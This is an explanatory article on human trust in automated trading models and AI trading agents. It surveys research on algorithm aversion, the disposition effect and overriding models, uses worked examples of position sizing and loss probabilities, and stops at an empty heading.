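# Human trust in automated trading models and the demand to override them

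## What does a person hand over when a model trades?

A trading model is a set of rules, or a program that has learned from past data, that decides what to buy or sell, when, and how much. Some are a line or two of arithmetic. Others are AI trading agents, programs built on a large language model that can research, decide and place trades for their user. Trading by a model's rules is called systematic trading; in discretionary trading, a person decides case by case. People adopt trading models partly for speed and cost, and partly because investors who follow their own judgement tend to repeat a few expensive mistakes. Yet many people who own or pay for a model still veto a trade, halve a position, or switch the program off for a week. An override is any human act that changes what the model would have done.

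### One trade from start to finish

In a simple example with invented numbers, Maria has $100,000 in an account and a program that trades a single fund tracking the US stock market. Every evening the program downloads its data, the fund's closing price, and compares that price with the average of the last 200 closing prices. The account should own the fund when the price is above the average and hold cash when it is below. Tonight the price is $412 and the average is $405, so the signal is to buy.

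Next, the program calculates the position size. Maria has set it so that an ordinary day's move in the fund changes her account's value by about half a percent. The fund moves about 1 percent on an ordinary day, so the program puts half the account into it, which comes to 121 shares at $412 each. It then sends a broker an order to buy 121 shares tomorrow at no more than $414 each. The last step is execution, the placing of the orders that carry out a trading decision. This takes a moment for 121 shares. A pension fund buying two million would use another program to split the order into small pieces and place them over hours, because one huge order would push up the price the pension fund pays.

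Maria can step in at each of these points. She can throw out a price that looks like a misprint, or ignore the signal because an election worries her. She can buy 60 shares, lower her limit and hope for a dip, or cancel whatever the broker has not yet bought. Waiting until Thursday to see how things settle is also an override, even if it hardly feels like interference, because the model would have bought on Tuesday. When the price later falls below the average and the signal is to sell, she gets the same chances again.

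Maria gives up less than the word "automation" suggests. An essay in the scholarly magazine Limn explains that trading algorithms send orders when preset conditions occur, but people still develop, test, refine and monitor them, and people take the profits and losses. Maria chose the 200 days and the half percent. She has given up making a new decision on the evening when she sees the price. This is a form of precommitment, which means binding oneself to a rule in advance so that a later impulse cannot change it. How tightly the rule binds her depends on what she can still do.

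### Degrees of control

| What the person keeps | What the model does without the person |
|---|---|
| Approving every trade | Proposes trades, but sends no order until the person agrees |
| Vetoing some trades | Makes every trade that the person does not stop in time |
| Changing settings | Makes every trade, under rules the person can rewrite |
| Switching the model off | Makes every trade until the person stops it |
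| Deciding how much money it gets | Makes every trade with whatever money the person leaves in |

Approval and veto have different effects when Maria doesn't respond, such as when she is asleep. The program can't make a trade that needs her approval, but it can make one that she only has the power to veto. Switching off may mean closing a program at the end of the day or using a kill switch, which immediately stops a model's trading and cancels its open orders.

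High-speed trading rules out some of these arrangements. In an example from *Cultures of High-frequency Trading* (Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert, 2016), a price change on the New York Stock Exchange takes around 13 milliseconds to affect the price of a related futures contract in Chicago. The fastest firms react in about 8 milliseconds. Nobody can approve or veto a trade that quickly, so the people in charge can control only the model's settings, whether it is switched on, and how much money it trades.

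The rows of the table also overlap. If Maria shortens her 200-day average to 150 days on the evening the program is about to sell a fund she likes, she both changes a setting and vetoes a trade.

### From the pit to the program

Financial markets used to centre on trading pits, where traders stood packed together and shouted their bids. Borch, Bondo Hansen and Lange (2015) argue in *Markets, Bodies, Rhythms* that pit traders of the early twentieth century tried to merge their own bodily rhythm with the market's. In the 1920s and 1930s, before there were computers, market observers began to worry that this rhythm was contagious and that traders might need some separation from it.

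Trading on screens created some of the distance. Traders sent each order with a mouse click until programs took over both the decision and the click. According to Lange and colleagues, regulation contributed to this change. New rules in the United States in 2005 and in the European Union in 2007 ended the effective monopolies of the old exchanges and spread trading over many venues. Someone then had to compare prices across all of them, which humans could not do efficiently. Borch and colleagues cite an estimate that high-frequency trading, in which programs trade within tiny fractions of a second, made up 48.5 percent of US share trading by the mid-2010s. High-frequency trading firms still have human traders, but they attune themselves more to their algorithms than to the market.

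Supporters of automation have often argued that cool, rational machines would replace people prone to panic and herding. The essay in Limn reports this claim skeptically, and doubters usually cite the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, programs bought and sold the same contracts among themselves at high speed, about a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within half an hour, and many of the algorithms that normally stand ready to trade withdrew. Prices recovered after a brief halt. Lange and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which programs designed to limit losses sold at lower and lower prices. When enough programs follow such rules at once, the result can look very much like a panic, even if no one is afraid.

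So the fact that machines trade without emotion is a weaker argument for automation than it seems. A better one is that a program need not share the specific habits that researchers have found in the records of ordinary investors.

### The habits that automation was meant to cure

The best documented of them is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. The economists Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman named it in 1985. Measuring it is harder than it looks, because in a rising market most of what anyone owns has gained, and so most of what anyone sells will have gained too. Kaustia (2018), in *Disposition Effect*, a review of the research, sets out the solution that Terrance Odean published in 1998. Whenever an investor sells something, the researcher sorts the stocks in the account into four groups: sold at a gain, sold at a loss,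 kept while showing a gain, and kept while showing a loss. The gains and losses on stocks the investor kept are "paper" gains and losses. Then:

Share of gains realised = gains sold ÷ (gains sold + paper gains)

Share of losses realised = losses sold ÷ (losses sold + paper losses)

Disposition effect = share of gains realised − share of losses realised

Suppose Maria also has an account in which she picks stocks herself. Of the twelve stocks in it, eight are worth more than she paid and four are worth less. She sells two winners and one loser, so her share of gains realised is 2/8, or 0.25, and her share of losses realised is 1/4, also 0.25. Her disposition effect is the difference between these shares, which is zero because she sold twice as many winners as losers and had twice as many to sell. If she sells the two winners but is unwilling to sell any losers, the second share drops to 0/4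 and her disposition effect is 0.25.

Odean applied this to 10,000 accounts at a US discount broker from 1987 to 1993. Investors realised 14.8 percent of the gains available to them and 9.8 percent of the losses, so they were about one and a half times as likely to realise a gain as a loss. The pattern disappeared in December, when the tax year is about to close and a realised loss lowers the tax bill, but it cost investors money during the rest of the year. *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (Ignatius, 1999), a summary of Odean's study, reports that the stocks' later performance did not justify the choices and that taxable accounts suffered most.

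The formula measures behaviour, whatever the motive. An investor who expects fallen stocks to bounce back will score above zero, and so will a program written to buy what has dropped and sell what has risen. An investor's score can also change. Chen and Ren (2026), in *Does social media information affect individual investor disposition effect?*, used Odean's formula on 4,210 real portfolios from the Chinese investment platform Xueqiu, covering 2016 to 2023. The disposition effect was weaker when the people an investor followed had posted more in the previous three days, and negative news was responsible for the weakening. An earlier study by Heimer, which they cite, found instead that joining a social network for investors nearly doubled the effect.

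Professionals have the habit too, but to a lesser degree. Kaustia cites studies finding that Chicago futures traders held losing positions longer than winning ones, and that US mutual funds were on average about 20 percent more likely to realise gains than losses. Experience weakens the habit slowly. In one study, the median investor was still almost twice as likely to realise a gain as a loss after ten years of trading. The most suggestive finding in the review is that when a fund changes managers, the new manager, who did not buy the losing stocks, tends to sell them, and the fund's performance improves.

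A trading model can assess a holding afresh each day. Maria's program sells when the price falls below the average, whether she bought at $350 or at $440, because its rules don't include her purchase price. Even very crude automation seems to help. *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) cites an experiment in which orders to sell automatically at preset prices reduced the disposition effect.

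Overconfidence hurts investors by making them trade too much. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, followed 66,465 households at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9 percent a year, while the average household earned 16.4 percent and the households that traded most earned 11.4 percent. They argue that overconfidence can explain that much trading, though brokerage records cannot show what investors were thinking.

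The figures are also old. The economists Cooper and Sha and a co-author objected when the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, relied on the study to propose new rules. Evidence from the era of commission-free trading is mixed. A UC Davis account of later work by Barber, Odean and two colleagues reports that the stocks most bought by users of Robinhood, a commission-free trading app, fell by 5 percent over the following month. But according to Chen and Ren's summary of his study, Welch found that Robinhood investors as a group had good returns, helped by their timing and steadfastness. The safest reading is that frequent trading was very costly in the 1990s and that how much it costs investors today is uncertain.

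Selling winners may add to investors' overconfidence. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, suspected that investors judge their skill by counting the sales that made money and forgetting the losers still in the account. To test this, they had each participant choose five stocks, and in every later round a computer sold one of them. For half the participants it sold a stock that had gained, and for the others one that had lost. The two groups were equally good at picking the better stocks (5.80 on average against 5.76), but those whose winners had been sold were more confident of beating other people. In a second experiment, they also went on to take more risk. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, people's belief that they can outdo a model may come partly from their habit of selling winners, which the model was supposed to remove.

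Some investors also chase recent performance, buying what has just done well and selling after it has done badly. For example, if a fund gains 20 percent one year and loses 10 percent the next, $100 left alone becomes $108. An investor who starts with $100 and adds another $100 after the good year ends up with $198, a loss of $2 even though the fund gained 8 percent over the two years.

*Mind the Gap 2026*, a report from the research firm Morningstar (Ptak, 2026), makes this comparison for nearly 23,000 US funds. Over the ten years to the end of 2025, the funds returned 9.9 percent a year, while the average dollar invested in them earned 8.7 percent. Ptak warns against blaming the whole gap on foolishness. Somebody who invests part of every pay cheque can also fall behind a fund's published return, without chasing high returns. The 1.2-point gap is better read as the combined effect of when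 investors put money in and took it out, whether from good habits or bad.

Performance chasing matters for trading models because it can easily continue after trading is automated. Maria can leave every trade to her program and still double her stake after a good year and withdraw half of it after a bad one. Some evidence suggests she might. Kaustia reports that people readily sell losing mutual funds, so the disposition effect does not seem to extend to them, and Gaudeul and Giannetti cite research in which the effect reversed once investors could blame someone else for the decision. People who hold on to losing stocks may therefore still be quick to abandon a model that loses money.

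### Three choices that are easy to confuse

Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm even though it performs at least as well as the human alternative. The definition excludes people who sensibly avoid a bad model. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have watched the algorithm do better overall. However, Gaudeul and Giannetti list several studies in which people preferred automated advice to human advice.

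Part of the disagreement may come from using one name for different choices. For example, Maria might be choosing between trading for herself and letting a model trade. If she refuses the model, she may doubt it, think highly of her own judgement, or enjoy trading, and we can't tell which from her refusal alone.

She might instead be choosing between a human manager and a model, such as a financial adviser and a robo-adviser, a service that chooses or manages a client's investments by algorithm. Much of the research has compared human and automated advice in this way. But if the manager and the robo-adviser would both trade without asking her, she gives up the decisions either way, so her preference shows something about whom or what she trusts and very little about whether she wants to make the final decisions herself.

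The choice between a model Maria can override and the same model without an override comes closest to isolating her wish for control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Gaudeul and Giannetti studied the question in trading, with a three-week experiment that offered some participants a program they could override and others one they could not. This choice can still mix motives, because a person may want an override out of a general wish to be in charge or a specific fear that the model will fail. A person may also favour the program in some of the three choices but not in others, as when Maria prefers it to her own judgement and to any adviser she has met but refuses to run it without an override.

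## Do people really refuse trading models that do better than they do?

Some people do, but the share varies between experiments. Investors who must choose between a human manager and an algorithm, and cannot trade for themselves, show little preference for the human. Experiments more often find reluctance to use a model when people can rely on their own judgement instead, although in the best test of that choice, people rejected human experts even more often than they rejected an algorithm.

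### A human manager or an algorithm

*Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023) is the cleanest test of the choice between a human fund manager and an algorithm. It studied 114 students in a laboratory at the University of Mannheim. In each of twelve sessions, the student who scored best on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager, and the others became investors. The investors couldn't trade, but they chose whether the fund manager or an algorithm would invest for them. Their pay depended on how well their choice did, less a fee.

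In each period, the manager and the algorithm each chose between a bond, which always paid €3, and a stock, which paid either €5 or €1. A good stock had a 70 percent chance of paying €5 and a bad one had a 30 percent chance. Both kinds were equally likely, and nobody knew which kind they had. The algorithm used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence. For example, if the stock pays €5 the first time, the chance that it is a good one rises from 50 to 70 percent. The chance of another €5 is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The stock's expected payoff is 0.58 × €5 + 0.42 × €1 = €3.32, which is more than the bond's €3, so the algorithm picks the stock. After six periods, a new stock arrived and the investors could change manager. They made this choice ten times.

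No strategy could beat the algorithm on average, but its choices often looked wrong because even a good stock pays €1 three times in ten. In a typical round of six periods, about 2.5 of its choices turned out worse than the alternative. It earned only 58 cents a round more than the human managers, or about 3 percent. Sound trading rules also lose often, and their advantage takes a long time to show.

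When the fees were equal, 56 percent of investors chose the algorithm at the start, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. The share fell to 44 percent in the fourth and fifth rounds, then rose to 63 percent by the end. Price mattered far more than who did the investing. In the opening choice, only 13 percent chose the human manager when the human's fee was €1 higher, and only 15 percent chose the algorithm when its fee was €1 higher. Investors didn't clearly punish the algorithm's mistakes more than the human's. They reacted somewhat more strongly when the algorithm fell behind than when it pulled ahead, but in a sample this small the difference could be due to chance.

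The investors did misjudge the role of luck. Germann and Merkle split each manager's results into what the decisions should have earned on average and the part due to chance. Investors' choices responded to luck, while the quality of the decisions had no detectable effect, even though investors could see every decision. This helps explain why they moved to the better manager so slowly.

### One's own decisions or an algorithm's

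The Mannheim investors had no control to give up when they chose the algorithm. *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2023) reports a Swedish experiment that comes closer to Maria's position. In it, 550 members of the public made 25 investment decisions, each time dividing 100 kronor among two or five assets whose returns depended on a coin toss. They learned only afterwards that they could replace their own decisions. A random third could replace them with an algorithm's, another third with those of a finance professional who would earn whatever the client earned, and the rest with those of a professional on a flat fee.

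The algorithm was the most popular of the three, with 37.9 percent delegating to it, compared with 25.9 percent for the professional with a stake in the result and 16.9 percent for the one on a flat fee. Although 62 percent refused the algorithm, even more refused the professionals, so the participants seem to have been reluctant to delegate to anyone rather than strongly averse to algorithms in particular. The timing probably added to this reluctance, because they had already done all the work and delegating couldn't save them any effort.

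It is also unclear how many of the people who refused the algorithm were wrong to do so. Its main advantage was that it avoided plain errors. In one decision, the first asset paid 1.20 kronor per krona invested if the coin came up tails, and the second paid 3.60 if it came up heads. Someone who puts 80 kronor in the first and 20 in the second gets 96 on tails and 72 on heads. A 60–40 split gives 72 on tails and 144 on heads, which has the same worst case and a much better best case. Holzmeister and colleagues scored everyone on how well they avoided errors like this, and the better scorers were less likely to delegate to the algorithm, as sensible people would be if they had some idea of whether they needed help. Overconfidence, measured in two ways, didn't predict who refused, but trust did. A person one standard deviation more trusting of investment algorithms had 2.7 times the odds of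 delegating to one.

Outside the experiment, the same people showed the opposite preference. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who invested rated how much they delegated to professionals at 3.4 on average and to algorithms at 1.7. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that few of them had ever been offered an algorithm, and that people may trust one built by researchers more than one built by a bank. The experiment's instructions also said the algorithm maximised expected profit for the chosen level of risk, which no real product can promise.

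### Following advice part of the way

Most experiments on this subject use a good algorithm, so they can only detect people using it too little. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, gave some of their participants a bad one. They showed 288 students at Osaka University a year of prices for an unnamed US stock and asked for a forecast of its price 30 days later. The students then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. Some knew that their algorithm had an average error of 4.9 percent, and the others that theirs had an average error of 18.4 percent. The students' own errors averaged about 8 percent in practice rounds. Tse and colleagues measured reliance like this:

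Reliance = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (algorithm's forecast − first forecast)

If Maria forecasts $100, the algorithm forecasts $110 and she settles on $104, her reliance is 0.4.

Students who went straight to the task had an average reliance of 0.52 on the good algorithm and 0.47 on the bad one. The difference was not statistically significant, although the bad algorithm's advertised error was nearly four times as large. Students who first practised and saw their own errors distinguished better between the two, with an average reliance of 0.44 on the good algorithm and 0.17 on the bad one, but they would have done better to ignore the bad one. In a version of the task where they had to submit either their own forecast or the algorithm's, using the bad algorithm raised their average error from 6.6 to 7.8 percent.

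Practice also made people less likely to choose the good algorithm. In the same version of the task, students without practice chose its forecast 62 percent of the time. Those who had practised chose it 48 percent of the time, even though they could see that it was much more accurate than they were. This looks like genuine algorithm aversion, though it didn't make their forecasts significantly worse. Tse and colleagues conclude that excessive reliance is the greater concern in at least some areas.

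People also partly follow advice from large language models. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Participants earned a bonus that depended on how their portfolio did in a simulation. Each then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their own. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. Both OpenAI models were current in spring 2024 and are now long out of date.

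Eighty-one percent of participants changed their portfolios. Nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway. To measure the effect of the advice itself, Choi and colleagues compared the two groups' final portfolios, which differed by 37 percent of the gap between the two recommendations. Adding a short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

Stopping halfway wasn't clearly a mistake. The recommendations differed mainly in how much risk they took, and the two groups ended up with similar Sharpe ratios (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns). More worryingly, 27 percent of participants thought afterwards that their original choice had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's. By Choi and colleagues' main calculation, this was true for 3 percent. People with this belief revised as much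 as everyone else but moved less in the AI's direction. Since they were asked after they had decided, some of them may have been justifying their choice.

The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have followed a person more closely. Earlier research suggests they might not have. Choi and colleagues cite studies in which people took advice from other people in much the same way, moving towards it but giving too much weight to their first opinion.

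Other recent work gives little sign that people especially distrust language models. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had participants judge whether answers to economic questions were correct, and they didn't favour answers attributed to human economists over those attributed to AI chatbots. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a laboratory study of language models as financial advisers, suggests that people may instead trust them too much. Its participants had trouble telling good advice from bad, and an adviser's personality could lead them to trust it even when it gave worse advice.

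Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025) gave 804 people an investment scenario in which an algorithm and a human expert disagreed. Participants were more inclined to follow the algorithm if they already liked algorithms, and the expert if they already thought well of experts. A sample with more people who like algorithms will therefore show less aversion to them.

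In all of these studies of language models, the AI gave advice or answered questions and the person made the final decision. The studies therefore don't show how many people would let an AI trading agent run unattended.

### What professional investors avoid

Allocators, who choose hedge funds for institutions such as pension funds, can consult long performance records. Yet Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) report in *Man vs. Machine* that, in their experience, some allocators, including some of the world's largest, partly or entirely avoid systematic hedge funds. The reasons the researchers have heard are that these funds are all alike, hard to understand, less transparent, disappointing to invest in, and bound to do worse because they use only past data.

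They also point out that at the end of 2014 systematic funds were 31 percent of hedge funds but managed only 26 percent of the money, so the average systematic fund was about a fifth smaller than the average discretionary one. Allocators' reluctance to invest in systematic funds could explain the difference, but so could other things, such as the funds' ages.

All four researchers had ties to Man Group, a large investment firm whose AHL division sells systematic funds. Harvey advised the firm, Rattray was its chief investment officer, Van Hemert worked at AHL, and Sinclair worked there until 2017. They had a commercial interest in showing that allocators were wrong to avoid such funds, and the claim that allocators do avoid them rests largely on the researchers' word.

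Their comparison of returns is easier to check. They took more than 9,000 funds from a commercial database and counted a fund as systematic if its description contained words such as "algorithm", "computer" or "model". They looked separately at macro funds, which bet on broad movements in things like currencies and interest rates, and equity funds, which trade shares. A fund can earn a good return just by owning shares while the stock market rises, so they estimated an equation of this form:

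Fund's return = alpha + (exposure to each factor × that factor's return) + error

A factor is a well-known source of return, such as the stock market or government bonds. Alpha is the return that the factors can't explain. Alpha divided by the volatility of the error gives the appraisal ratio, which is higher for funds that earn their alpha steadily. The results for June 1996 to December 2014, after fees, were:

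| Fund type | Return above short-term interest rate (% a year) | Alpha (% a year) | Appraisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01 | 4.85 | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86 | 1.57 | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.88 | 1.11 | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09 | 1.22 | 0.25 |

The evidence that systematic macro funds do better than discretionary ones is weaker than it looks in the table. Their alpha is 3.28 points a year higher, but the t-statistic is 1.66, below the value of about 2 that researchers usually require before ruling out chance. The systematic macro funds' alpha of 4.85 percent also includes a credit of about 3.2 points because these funds, like insurance, tended to pay off in turbulent markets. Among equity funds, the gap in alpha is practically zero.

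The results undercut the allocators' reasons for avoiding systematic funds. These funds did no worse than discretionary funds, and Harvey and colleagues found that they differed from one another about as much as discretionary funds did. But the results don't show that allocators lost money by avoiding systematic funds, and the researchers say only that the aversion "may be unjustified".

Sorting funds by keywords is crude, since a fund that mentions a model may still leave the decisions to its managers. In *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models*, Chuang and Kuan (2025) instead trained a language model on descriptions of macro funds that the database company had already classified. The language model sorted 93 percent of a held-back test set correctly, and they used the results to compare 5,034 funds from 1994 to 2015.

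The two styles had almost identical average returns before adjustment. After adjustment, systematic macro funds had the higher average alpha, by roughly 2.5 to 3.8 points a year on the most plausible reading of the monthly figures. Systematic equity funds led by less than a point in four of the five versions of the calculation and trailed slightly in the other.

Systematic funds compared less favourably on the share of individual funds with convincing records. Chuang and Kuan tested each fund's alpha with a method that limits false positives, because among thousands of funds some will do well by luck. In the seven-factor version, 22.0 percent of discretionary funds and 18.7 percent of systematic funds passed. Among macro funds, where the systematic style had its biggest average lead, 15.4 percent of discretionary funds and 10.0 percent of systematic funds passed. An allocator who wants a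 single fund with a proven record could reasonably care more about these figures than about the averages.

Chuang and Kuan used the same database as Harvey and colleagues and nearly the same years, so their study checks how the funds were sorted but adds little independent evidence about performance. Both datasets also ended more than a decade ago.

Allocators give up the trading decisions whichever kind of fund they pick, so if they do avoid systematic funds, it is most likely because they distrust the method.

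### How common is the reluctance?

Dietvorst and colleagues first observed algorithm aversion in people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes, and the results of these studies fit that pattern only in part. In Mannheim, support for the algorithm dipped after the early rounds but then recovered. In Osaka, students who saw the good algorithm's errors next to their own chose its forecast 55 percent of the time, slightly more often than those who had seen only their own errors. In both experiments people could compare the algorithm's mistakes with a human's, which may have made them more forgiving. The Swedish and Korean participants had seen no results from the algorithm.

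None of these four experiments put participants' own money at risk. The worst outcome was a small payment instead of a larger one. Somebody who has watched a model lose a fifth of their savings may behave differently.

The kind of choice people are given explains more. Germann and Merkle reviewed nine other studies of financial decisions, of which five found aversion to algorithms, three had mixed results and one, the Swedish experiment, found a preference for them. They note that several of the nine, unlike their own study, let people invest for themselves, so overconfidence and a feeling of control can make people less willing to use the algorithm. Others told participants little about how the algorithm worked, or involved a moral question.

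Low use of robo-advisers is poor evidence of refusal, because many people have never considered one. Germann and Merkle also report a 2019 survey of 2,061 German adults, in which only 29 percent had heard of investment algorithms. Of those who had, 7 percent said they invested with a robo-adviser, but 48 percent would have picked an algorithm over a human manager to manage a hypothetical €20,000.

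There is no single rate of refusal. About half of investors accept an algorithm in place of a human manager, and in Sweden nearly four in ten accepted one in place of decisions they had already made. These figures don't measure how many people refuse a model they know is better for them, and neither group could keep the model and override it occasionally. In experiments where people could combine an algorithm's advice with their own judgment, most used some of the advice but kept part of the decision for themselves, which suggests that many would choose a model they could occasionally override.

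## Why does trust fall after losses, even when the model is sound?

A sound trading model still loses money much of the time. Its owner sees losses long before there are enough results to show whether the model has an edge, and has to decide in the meantime whether to leave it alone. Experiments suggest that people often read too much into early results.

### How often a good model loses

Suppose Maria's program has a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10 percent a year. Its average return is then 10 percentage points above what she would earn on cash. If yearly returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the program will trail cash in about 16 percent of years, when its return is more than one standard deviation below average.

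Over shorter periods losses are more common, because the average return shrinks in proportion to time while volatility shrinks only with its square root. Over a month, the average is 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83 points and the volatility is 10 ÷ √12 = 2.89 points. The average is now only 0.29 standard deviations above zero, and 39 percent of months are losses. In general:

Chance of a loss = Φ(−S × √T)

Here S is the Sharpe ratio, T is the length of the period in years, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x standard deviations. With 252 trading days in a year, the formula gives:

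| Period | Chance of a loss, Sharpe ratio 1 | Chance of a loss, Sharpe ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 16% | 31% |
| Month | 39% | 44% |
| Day | 47% | 49% |

If Maria checks her account every evening, she will see about 120 losing days in a typical year and may be tempted to override the program after any of them.

Good years are also weak evidence that a model works. The standard error of an average return is the yearly volatility divided by the square root of the number of years. After T years, a model with a Sharpe ratio of S should therefore have an average return S × √T standard errors above zero. Reaching the usual threshold of two takes (2 ÷ S)² years, which is four years at a Sharpe ratio of 1 and sixteen at 0.5. At 0.44, the appraisal ratio that Harvey and colleagues found for systematic macro funds, it takes about 21 years. These figures understate the time needed, because bad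 luck will leave about half of all sound models below the threshold at that point.

Counting trades gives a similar answer. Suppose a model is right 55 percent of the time and its wins and losses are the same size. A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time on average, with a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √n after n trades. The model's 5-point advantage equals two standard errors when √n is 20, which takes 400 trades. Maria's program may trade only a few times a year, so it could take decades to make that many.

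Losing streaks are no more informative. In 100 trades, this model has about a 65 percent chance of losing five in a row at some point, compared with about 81 percent for a coin toss.

### Mistakes by people and mistakes by algorithms

People are bad at recognising this kind of noise. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reviews research in which forecasters saw patterns in random fluctuations and projected them into the future. Maria could likewise mistake her program's three bad months for a trend.

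She may also be harder on the program than she would be on a person. This idea comes from five experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. In the first, 361 participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. They had to choose whether their own ten forecasts or a statistical model's would decide their pay, which could be up to $10.

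Before choosing, some participants saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results. A third group saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. The model was slightly more accurate than the participants. In the group that saw both, its average error was 23 percentiles and theirs was 27.

A later experiment in the series used the same design with 1,036 people online, who ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. This time the human error was nearly twice the model's. Two re-analyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the number in each group who bet on the model, which works out as follows:

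| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model, business students | Chose the model, airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 65% | 54% |
| Only their own results | 63% | 60% |
| Only the model's results | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Participants' own mistakes hardly changed what they chose, but many became unwilling to use the model after seeing it make smaller ones. The effect was much larger in the first experiment than in the second. It also appeared when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so pride in their own work can't be the whole explanation.

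Avoiding the model was more understandable among people who saw only its results, because they had nothing to compare them with. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of those who saw both the model's and the human's results had watched the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

High expectations of the model probably contributed to the fall in trust. In the airline experiment, participants who had seen no results expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, and the true figure was about 2, which was a smaller shortfall. Participants also thought they were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which may have made their own errors look temporary.

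Later experiments have not consistently found this double standard. Germann and Merkle reported that investors in Mannheim did not clearly punish an algorithm's mistakes more than a human manager's. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) tested for it with 87 people who forecast river levels. Everyone received the same advice, but half thought it came from an algorithm and half from an expert. The advice was badly wrong in the first round and good in the next nine. The study detected no difference between the groups in how their use of the advice changed after the bad forecast. By the tenth round, reliance on the algorithm had recovered more than reliance on the expert. The results do not support a large double standard, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

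Reviews that pool many experiments suggest any general dislike of algorithms is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that, on average, people responded less favourably to AI by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with large differences between settings. That figure covers attitudes to AI of every kind, not only reactions to its mistakes.

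### Holding on through a fall

Unlike those experiments, the one in Szeli's *UX in AI* (2020) showed people a steadily shrinking investment. 258 people in Germany, about half of them customers of the robo-adviser Ginmon, watched an imaginary €10,000 portfolio fall in value and decided at five points whether to hold or sell. Szeli told them that the manager was an investment adviser, an investment adviser named Charles, an algorithm, or an algorithm named Charles.

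Sixty-two percent of people never sold. Szeli compared the rest using hazard ratios, which measure how quickly one group sells compared with another. With the human Charles as the baseline, the ratio was 1.3 for the unnamed adviser, 2.1 for the unnamed algorithm and 2.9 for the algorithm named Charles, so people were quickest to abandon the algorithm with a human name.

The evidence that participants were less patient with algorithms in general is weaker. The difference between the two unnamed managers, which is the fairest comparison, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064). Participants also said they would give 70 percent of a new €10,000 to an algorithm and 30 percent to a human adviser. The portfolio kept falling, so those who sold first lost least. The experiment measured how long people put up with imaginary losses, but it can't show whether they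 were right to do so.

### The hope of a perfect call

Markets are very hard to predict, which may itself put people off using algorithms. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*) found that people were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when the task was more unpredictable. This seems strange, because an unpredictable task is just as hard for a human.

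One explanation is that people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is slightly off, but much less about the difference between a bad forecast and a slightly worse one. Suppose a model's forecasts of a share price are always wrong by $3. Maria's own forecasts are exactly right half the time and wrong by $8 the other half, so her average error is $4. If her annoyance equals the square root of the error, it averages √3 = 1.73 with the model's forecasts and (0 + √8) ÷ 2 = 1.41 with her own. She will therefore prefer her own forecasts, although they are less accurate on average.

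Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes participants who could rely on themselves or on an algorithm that always used the best strategy. More of them chose themselves as the task became more uncertain. This was true even of people who recognised the algorithm was better on average, because they thought they had a better chance of being exactly right. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, reports 16 more studies that point to the same preference, including some in which participants' choices affected their pay.

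In trading, the perfect call is buying at the very bottom or selling at the very top. Maria's 200-day rule will almost never do this, since it buys only after the price has climbed above its average, but her own judgement might. Dietvorst and Bharti studied forecasts, not trading profits, so it is only an inference that the same hope of a perfect call makes people override trading models, but it would explain why a dull, profitable rule is hard to stick with.

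People readily turn to AI over human experts to forecast stock trends, according to MIT Sloan (2025), which announced a different review of the research. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be true if people prefer an algorithm's forecasts to an expert's and still hope to make a perfect forecast themselves.

### Does experience help?

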